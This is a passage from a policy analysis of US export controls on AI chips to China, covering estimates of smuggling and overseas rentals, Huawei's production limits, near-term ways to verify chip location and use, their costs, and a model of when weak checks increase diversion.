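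This evidence covers only the evasion that somebody noticed. Prosecutors charge only what they can prove, which may be much less than what happened. The Super Micro indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Investigations also take time, so cases from 2025 may still be secret. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* adds that officials underestimate evasion because they look at tactics one at a time, while smugglers combine them.

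A lower bound on smuggling should count only proven deliveries, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips involved may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore calls its tally neither a ceiling nor a floor, although it is almost certain that the true figure is higher. A rise in prosecutions doesn't necessarily mean that smuggling is growing, since investigators may only be working harder.

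Estimating total diversion from known cases requires an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, which makes the total four times the known amount. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range runs from 10 to 80 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from ten times the known amount down to 1.25 times. Nobody has measured the detection rate for the chip controls themselves.

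A detection rate of 25 per cent may also deter less than it seems to. The smuggler in the earlier example gave up when the chance of capture reached 20 per cent, but that assumed officials would seize the chips. If they discover the sale only after delivery and can't recover the proceeds, the smuggler keeps the $10 million profit and pays only the $20 million penalty. The chance of capture would then have to reach 50 per cent to deter the smuggler.

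### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American rules restricted where a chip could go but generally not who could use it over the internet. A Chinese company could legally rent time on Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Japan. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use when it licensed exports to foreign data centres, but chose not to. It had few powers over data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there isn't an export.

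Chinese companies used this route heavily. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that the internet company Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

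ChinaTalk estimates that by early 2026 China could use about a million H100-equivalents this way, more than it had from any other source.

| Source of China's compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
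| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

In a companion article, a ChinaTalk colleague estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The colleague concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

The rental figure is the least certain in the table. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is all the computing power available to rent worldwide, minus what American frontier developers use. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure, but cloud companies don't publish the number and apparently don't give it to the US government either. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecasts that rentals could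 provide a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The November rule may make that forecast too high.

Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained major models on chips rented in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that such chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. This objection seems weak, since most of the traffic during training passes between chips in the same building.

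Renting is better for the United States than smuggling in one respect, because a government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer but can't switch off a smuggled H100 that has no licence lock. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese developers from their use of American clouds, and that some officials may prefer to hold the threat of a cut-off in reserve. However, a company that finishes training a model before it is cut off can copy the model to its own computers.

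### China's compute under free sale

China has acquired a large amount of compute despite the controls, but it has much less than the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In a narrower count that leaves out smuggled chips, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

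Any estimate of how many AI chips China would have had without the controls is guesswork. Before the controls, Nvidia held about 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia would probably have supplied most of the extra chips.

H20 sales give one way to estimate part of the computing power that the controls kept from Chinese buyers. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for it. That bought them about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At about $25,000 per H100, the manufacturer's price implied by two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. The rules on chip performance therefore reduced what Chinese buyers got by around 500,000 H100-equivalents in this period. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing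 power smuggled over 2024 and 2025 is larger than that.

Smuggling may therefore have made up for all of this loss, at least in arithmetic speed. But the calculation leaves out the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies could never legally buy, and any extra money they would have spent if better chips had been on sale. It also overstates the harm to companies that wanted chips for inference, where the H20 does well.

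Other comparisons consider hypothetical sales. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the sale would roughly double ChinaTalk's total for China, which includes rentals. The Institute for Progress concluded that the B30A, a Blackwell chip proposed for the Chinese market, would let Chinese developers build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. It also observed that when factories can't meet world demand, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for everyone else. Unrestricted sales would then narrow the gap in computing power by increasing China's supply and leaving fewer chips for American developers.

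Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents have been sold worldwide. Without the controls, Chinese companies would own 3 million if they had bought 15 per cent of that total, or 5 million if they had bought 25 per cent. These shares are assumptions rather than forecasts, since the share they would have bought is unknown. The median estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are that Chinese companies have about 1.8 to 2 million inside China, including smuggled chips. The controls reduced China's stock under either assumption, but the reduction ranges from about 1 million to more than 3 million depending on the share assumed.

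### Shortages and Chinese-made chips

Chinese developers give differing accounts of how short of computing power they are. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026), an article about the gap in computing power, reported that industry leaders were more cautious about overtaking the United States than the headlines suggested. ByteDance has indicated that it needs Nvidia's chips, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. But several Chinese start-ups told reporters in 2024 that controlled chips were easy to get, and one founder thought the country already had more than 100,000 H100s.

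Prices are probably better evidence than interviews, but they conflict too. In two deals on Epoch AI's list, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million (28 per cent extra), and servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million (about 106 per cent extra). Buyers who pay that much more must find the chips hard to obtain elsewhere. Yet CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Both could be true if large companies that need many chips together face a shortage while small users can easily rent capacity.

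China's own chips fill only part of the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The difference in computing power is far larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4 per cent of Nvidia. The Institute for Progress is more pessimistic about Huawei. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites its estimate that the company will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. (Both figures describe peak speed on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in use.)

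Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its transistors are about half as dense as those in Nvidia's newest chips. Defects are also a problem, because a single one can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, the share of dies that work. With an invented rate of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a simple model predicts that this cut would raise yield from 14 to 30 per cent.

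The tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. China produces little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. The processor dies in Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, also came largely from TSMC. ChinaTalk counts 499,000 H100-equivalents of that chip as Chinese production. A substantial part of China's "domestic" computing power therefore depends on foreign parts, and estimates of smuggled chips don't include that computing power.

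The gap in cost is smaller than the gap in output. Epoch AI assumes that the version of the Ascend 950 with the fastest memory sells for about $20,000. At that price, it provides 0.10 trillion operations per second per dollar, compared with 0.34 for Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000. The two chips may be equal in memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for inference.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite imagery that the data centre of that name, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

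### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics say the controls created the rival they were supposed to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips must buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money, customers and engineers who learn to use its software. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claims that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* makes a more modest claim, that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to support training. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, a large training run without American chips is already possible.

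The critics are right that restrictions on Nvidia increase demand for Huawei's chips, but extra orders can't lead to many extra chips while memory and manufacturing limit Huawei's output. American restrictions on lithography machines and memory hold down that output. This could change as Chinese memory production grows, although Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory.

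Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. The Chinese government made domestic semiconductors a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the chip controls. It has also turned down American chips. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, but in August Chinese regulators told companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips. They have also required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

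The H200 was a bigger test. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, on the same day that the Justice Department revealed a smuggling investigation called Operation Gatekeeper (The Wire China, 2026). The chip was old, but the Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in the world mainly used its generation of chips. Even so, a Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By December Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 there.

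This supports the view that relaxing the controls won't make China give up on Huawei. It is weaker evidence that China would have built up Huawei just as fast if the controls had never existed. By 2025 Beijing had seen the United States block one chip after another, so it had good reason to refuse the next offer if it expected another ban. American licence conditions may also have held back sales, since they reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips. Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells abroad, which made an older chip less attractive.

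A related objection is that scarcity led Chinese developers to get more out of fewer chips. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for training capable models at low cost, but its success is poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware. DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, and Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that its latest models used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers everywhere also have reasons to cut costs, and American companies can apply published methods to many more chips.

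The loss to American companies is easier to see. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Its data-centre computing revenue still grew by 50 per cent over the year. As long as buyers elsewhere want every chip Nvidia can make, a lost Chinese sale mostly changes who gets the chip. The lasting loss would come later, if supply caught up with demand after Chinese developers had become used to Huawei's software.

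### Cause and effect

The clearest evidence of the controls' effects comes from April 2025, when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. Over the next three months, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to the Financial Times, and Chinese companies did more of their training abroad. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July. Blackwell chips were also becoming easier to find that spring, which probably explains some of the smuggling. Still, the timing supports the claim that tighter controls on one route send buyers to others. Any estimate of a control's benefit should therefore subtract the computing power buyers obtain through those other routes.

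The controls probably also left China with less computing power than free sale would have. They made legal chips worse for the price, smugglers could charge a premium, and neither smuggling nor Chinese production came close to matching Nvidia's output. This holds across most of the plausible range for smuggling. At Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, though, China would have close to 3 million in total, about what it would own with a 15 per cent share of the world's chips.

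The controls don't account for the whole gap between the United States and China. American companies have far more money to spend on chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Beijing has also blocked some purchases that Washington would have allowed. The restrictions on manufacturing equipment and memory matter too, and comparing national totals cannot separate their effect from that of the restrictions on finished chips.

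The link from chips to models is even harder to establish. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed exclusively in China by 2025 and whose hardware was public. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers clearly relied on American hardware, so a shortage of it could slow them, but they obtained enough of it, legally or otherwise, to build the other 20.

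## What could governments check within a year?

Within about a year, governments could probably check which country most AI chips are in, provided the chips are running and connected to the internet. Checking who uses the chips, and for what, would be much harder. Both conclusions draw on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* by Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald, which assesses ten checks that could start within about a year using existing technology, legal powers or institutions.

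| Question | Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Something similar |
| | On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Yes |
| | Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only | Something similar |
| | Video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively invasive | Something similar |
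| | Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| | Delay-based location verification | High | Not invasive | No |
| Who has them? | Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Yes |
| | Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Something similar |
| What are they used for? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive | Something similar |
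| | Audits of computing sold by cloud companies | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |

The authors based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the checks. They considered three kinds of violator: well-resourced buyers linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers whose main business is supplying forbidden destinations. A check rates "high" if all three would find it hard to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated violator could get around it, and "low" if a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. Intrusiveness depends on how much access the check needs to a company's buildings, systems or confidential information.

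All three "high" ratings are for location checks, and only delay-based verification has one without requiring invasive access. Some of these ratings seem generous, since smugglers have already deceived on-site inspectors and Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to fool a delay-based check. By their definition, "medium" might suit on-site inspection and delay-based verification better when the violator is a state.

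### Documents, visits and cameras

In a document check, an auditor traces the paperwork for a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre. The auditor compares the licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records, and investigates any mismatch. Forged papers can defeat this check. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*.

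The paper trail also gets harder to follow with each resale. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know, or deliberately avoid learning, that the reseller intends to divert them. A foreign reseller is liable under American law, but BIS may need another government's help to see its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers.

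On-site inspectors need to know what they should find. BIS can look up how many chips a company was licensed to receive, but those records show total shipments over time, not what is in a building today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres in a special approval programme. Even a rough figure can help inspectors spot a building too small to hold all the chips a company has bought.

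Inspectors can make deception harder by choosing which machines to inspect and checking that they work. They can also have a running chip attest to its identity with a secret key, which is far harder to copy than a serial-number sticker.

Video reduces auditors' need to travel. Fixed cameras let an auditor watch the racks continuously, and each camera should be visible to at least one other so that tampering is recorded. In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera around the data centre and follows the auditor's instructions. The main danger is a convincing fake, because AI can now generate video in real time. Auditors can respond with unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. The IAEA and United Nations inspectors in Iraq have both used fixed cameras, though as a supplement to other inspections.

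### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a challenge from a server at a known place, often called a landmark server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The earlier limit of 1,500 kilometres for the same reply assumed that the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 50 per cent faster than in fibre.

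Suppose the server is in Singapore and an exporter wants to know whether a chip sold there has moved to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A round trip to Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and more than 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hong Kong.

If a holder delays a reply so that it takes 30 milliseconds instead of 10, for example by sending it by a longer route, the radius of the circle around the server grows from 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres. The true location is still inside the circle, but so is Hong Kong, and the holder can no longer prove that the chip isn't there. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that such a wide circle should itself arouse suspicion.

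A relay won't make the chip look nearer. A computer beside the Singapore server could receive the challenge quickly, but it would have to forward the challenge to the chip in Hong Kong and wait for a signature, which takes as long as contacting the chip directly.

The relay works if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, because the computer can then sign the reply itself. The server would receive a valid signature within a millisecond or two, so the chip would appear to be nearby. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract these keys. They propose identifying a chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. These fingerprints could make impersonation harder, but small tests can't show that they would be reliable across millions of chips.

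Several landmark servers can narrow the location. Each server's estimated distance to the chip puts it within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues describe triangulating the chip's position this way. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a proposal for checking where websites are hosted, used three verifiers around the claimed location. The verifiers also timed signals between one another to measure the local network's speed.

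Adjusting for local network speed gives a more precise estimate of a chip's location, but it can also make the check easier to fool. Internet traffic rarely follows a straight line, so a verifier might assume that signals on a slow network cover only 100 kilometres per millisecond. It would then conclude from a 10-millisecond round trip that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler with a direct private fibre could get the same reply time from a chip 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private links can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A verifier can avoid this error by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light, but this enlarges the area where the chip could be.

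The landmark servers must also be trustworthy. An adversary who controls one can report false times, and an honest server listed at the wrong address can cause a similar error.

### How precise are the checks?

The best measured results come from a rented cloud machine with a GPU. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used round-trip times from internet probes to test the machine's true location and 11 false ones around the world. The timings ruled out nine of the 11 false locations and accepted the true one. Of the 169 probes that replied, one reported a time too short to be physically possible from its listed address. The method discarded it because its result disagreed with the others.

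This suggests that public networks can often disprove a false location. But two of the false locations weren't disproved, and 11 attempts are too few to estimate how often the check would miss smuggled chips. The experiment also didn't test the check against someone who had taken a chip apart to extract its key.

Developers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers from Google's cloud service. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and Avellar and Grunewald both mention the prototype, but neither gives a figure for its accuracy. Nvidia has privately demonstrated its own version, which estimates a chip's location from delays to Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as optional software, intended first for Blackwell chips. (A version of it has since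 become part of Fleet Intelligence.)

Even under the best conditions, such a system would struggle to locate a chip more precisely than within about 20 kilometres, according to an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that El Español cites. At fibre speeds, 20 kilometres adds only 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip. That precision is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

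Location checks are harder near borders. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* cites earlier research finding that connections at the edge of a network add about 5 milliseconds. If all of that delay falls within the measured round trip, it adds 500 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there might not be able to show that a chip in the same city is outside southern China. Placing landmark servers inside or beside the data centres would remove much of the extra delay. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

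GPS is more precise outdoors, but its signals don't reliably reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that authenticated satellite signals may be harder to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring machines regularly check that they are still together. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, though the check wouldn't reveal where the group had gone.

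### Chips that don't answer

A smuggler has little reason to let a diverted chip respond, so the system would mostly show which chips had stopped responding. Someone would then have to find out why.

Location checks also can't detect chips before they are installed, and Transformer reports that smuggling usually happens in transit, when the chips are still in boxes. But if the rules require every buyer to register each chip and connect it by a deadline, a chip that hasn't responded by then may have been smuggled.

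Many chips will go silent for innocent reasons. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of a million exported chips would fail permanently each year, or 12 a day. Network faults and maintenance would silence many more temporarily. Officials could require owners to hand in failed chips, which would resolve many of the permanent cases without a visit.

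Random return requests extend this idea to working chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check whether the chips were replicas or had swapped serial numbers, and then return them. BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

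They expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already swap. Whether they are right depends on how large a diversion officials want to find. A site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year. If 20 per cent of its chips have gone to China, 14 random requests have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Having the same chance of finding a 1 per cent diversion would take the 300 checks calculated earlier, almost seven times the number of chips the site normally replaces in a year.

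Meeting the deadline doesn't prove that a returned chip was in the right country, since someone could fly it from southern China to Malaysia in a few hours. Requiring a recognised courier makes this harder. The smuggler would also have to persuade the Chinese buyer to remove that particular chip from a working server and send it back at once. This might be possible for one chip, but it would be much harder for dozens at a time.

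These requests depend on a register of each chip and its owner, which BIS does not have. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the initial export. CNAS (2025) recommended that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would provide much of the information a register needs.

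### Who has the chips, and what do they use them for?

A location check can confirm that a chip is in an approved data centre even when a prohibited company is renting it. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

Exporters can find out more about buyers before selling to them. Most already collect a buyer's name, address and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also identify the buyer's real owners, subsidiaries and senior managers, and the data centre where it plans to use the chips. Software would compare these names with sanctions lists and company records to find links to restricted businesses.

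Using software to trace who owns a chip buyer might expose a shell company that a document review would accept. However, this check depends on good records, and the software may miss an owner hidden behind companies in several countries. The check also can't show what the buyer does with the chips after buying them.

An auditor could check whether exporters had done this work properly, but an exporter might leave a suspicious customer out of its reports. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing the reports with licences and shipment records. If the records showed that a customer had bought more than the reporting threshold but the exporter had filed no customer check, officials would know to question the exporter.

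It is even harder to establish what a customer uses the chips for. Exporters can compare the stated purpose with the customer's business, and might ask why a small biology laboratory needs a huge cluster. But a careful smuggler would choose a front company with a more plausible reason, such as a cloud business, so this comparison gets a low rating.

Cloud audits could measure how much computing each customer uses. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the time they run. An H100's peak speed is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so a customer who rents 5,000 of them for 90 days and uses 40 per cent of that speed performs about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the customer splits the work equally among four providers, each sees only 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Under a rule requiring reports above 10<sup>25</sup>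 operations, none of them would have to report the work unless they shared information and counted the total.

Avellar and Grunewald presented these audits mainly as preparation for future rules, because American export rules didn't directly regulate cloud access at the time. The BIS rule of November 2026 makes the audits more immediately useful. It sets its threshold in capacity, so an auditor can start by counting the chips each customer may use at once, which is easier than calculating total operations. The auditor must still find out who owns the customer, and a company that stays below the threshold could use its capacity for almost anything.

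### Cost and BIS's capacity

In September 2026, CSET published a comparison of ways to verify chip location. It found that the two best methods were physical inspections and ping-based verification, its name for delay-based checks. CSET favoured ping-based checks in its cost-benefit analysis and concluded that the most effective system would probably add a small number of inspections. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET also found ping-based verification the cheapest option.

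The estimated costs of a landmark network help explain this result. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, that the network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would add less than $1 million. An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even at the top of the first range, the servers would cost about as much each year as 500 H100s.

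Inspections get more expensive as the number of sites grows. There is no published register of American chips abroad, but the worldwide total and national shares given earlier imply that roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, BIS would need about 3,600 inspectors to check them all annually.

Sampling would greatly reduce the number of checks. If those chips were in 500 data centres and inspectors checked 300 chips at each, they would make 150,000 checks a year, which would take 150 inspectors. If each inspector cost $250,000 a year including travel, the total would be $37.5 million, or three to fifteen times the cost of the landmark servers. The number of sites and the cost per inspector are illustrative. The servers could also check every connected chip daily, rather than a small sample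 once a year.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. The servers in the Super Micro indictment alone were worth more than five times that, and BIS must also use its budget to license and police many other goods. Avellar and Grunewald don't think the increase would close the agency's resource gap, and they describe its technology as outdated. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to a Bloomberg article on how staff shortages and licensing delays could hold back the administration's plans to export more chips.

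BIS could therefore afford a landmark network more easily than a large inspection force. But it would still need people to investigate alerts, and thousands of alerts could overwhelm the agency. Exporters or accredited private auditors would have to do much of the routine work, and no auditors are yet accredited for this purpose.

### Is chip tracking unproven?

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, called for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress passed any chip-tracking law. In a letter quoted by Transformer, they warned that the requirements could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals."

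There is good evidence that the basic method is feasible, including the H100 demonstrations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report from two sources that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips. BIS has also named delay-based verification as a possible way to meet the conditions of one of its export authorisations, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

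These examples are weaker evidence that the method would catch smugglers. Alphabet owns the chips and controls the data centres, so the people running the machines have no obvious reason to deceive the system. Export controls must deal with buyers who may alter software, delay replies or attack the hardware. The industry is right that a large trial under those conditions would be much better evidence than the demonstrations so far.

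Governments may not need to complete such a trial before making any use of the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a tracking requirement, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than mechanisms built into tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, because someone equipping a data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive if the smuggler must extract each key separately, but it fails if one software flaw exposes the keys of every chip of the same model.

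Hoefer argues more broadly against tracking, saying that smugglers could route signals through proxies, that the system would attract hackers, and that most of the burden would fall on honest companies. Proxies are a limited threat to a properly timed check, because a relay without the key can't make a distant chip reply sooner. But a database showing the location of every advanced chip would be valuable to an attacker, and honest companies would have to explain each failed or disconnected chip. Governments could reduce the risk from hacking by storing only the country in which a chip replied, though investigators would then have less information.

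The industry and its critics also disagree about the timetable. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have given companies 180 days after it became law to comply. Opponents replied that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. IAPS estimated that a firmware update using the existing keys could take as little as six months. A year therefore seems realistic for chips that already have suitable keys and can receive the update, but not for redesigning the hardware to resist physical attacks.

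## When does a weak control create false confidence?

A weak check does harm when someone accepts more risk because of it. A smuggler who fools an inspector would also have got the chips without an inspection, so the failed inspection alone makes nothing worse. It does harm if an official approves a larger order or a legislature relaxes a rule because the inspection found nothing, and smugglers then get more chips than they would have with no inspection.

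Suppose 100 foreign buyers order chips, and 20 of them plan to divert theirs. A check misses half of the diverters and never accuses an honest buyer, so it clears 80 honest buyers and 10 diverters. The chance that a cleared buyer is a diverter is 10 in 90, or 11 per cent, down from 20 per cent before the check. But if officials treat a clean result as proof of honesty, they will be wrong about one in nine of the buyers they clear.

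Without the check, diverters get 20,000 chips. With it, they get 10,000, provided the government refuses to supply the buyers it catches. But if the government trusts the check enough to let each cleared buyer order 3,000 chips, the ten undetected diverters get 30,000, which is 1.5 times what all the diverters would have got without the check.

### The backfire rule

Suppose buyers would order *N* chips without a check, and diverters would place a share *d* of those orders. If the check has a miss rate of *m* and multiplies orders by *k*, diversion changes from *dN* to *kmdN*. The check therefore increases diversion when *km* exceeds 1.

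The share of diverters cancels out, which helps because estimates of smuggling are very uncertain, but the result then depends entirely on the miss rate. The table assumes that a fifth of buyers are diverters, as in the example.

| Miss rate | Chance that a cleared buyer diverts | Diversion if exports triple, compared with no check | Growth in exports above which the check backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
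| 10% | 2% | 0.3 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 6% | 0.75 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 11% | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 17% | 2.4 times | 1.25 times |

The rule assumes that the check causes the growth. If the government would have tripled exports anyway, a check that misses half of the diverters still halves diversion. In a real dispute, it may be hard to establish whether the check caused the growth, because a government that wants to sell more chips for commercial reasons can also cite the check.

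The rule also assumes that diverters place the same share of orders after the expansion as before. If exports expand into riskier countries and the share rises from 20 to 30 per cent, tripled exports produce 2.25 times the original diversion instead of 1.5. If the check instead deters a third of the diverters, tripled exports leave diversion at its original level.

The limit on export growth also assumes that officials stop every diversion they detect. If they act on only half of their detections, a check that misses 50 per cent of diverters works like one that misses 75 per cent, and exports can grow by only a third before the check backfires. The limit depends slightly on the definition of growth, which in the example means growth in orders per cleared buyer. If it instead means growth in total exports, measured after officials have turned away the diverters they caught, the limit for a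 50 per cent miss rate is 1.8 times instead of 2.

More diversion isn't always a mistake. In the example, honest buyers receive 240,000 chips instead of 80,000, and a government might knowingly accept 10,000 extra diverted chips in return. A government with false confidence doesn't know it is making that trade. An official who believes that the miss rate is 10 per cent, when it is really 50, expects diversion to fall from 20,000 chips to 6,000 after exports triple, but it rises to 30,000.

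### Would location checks justify more exports?

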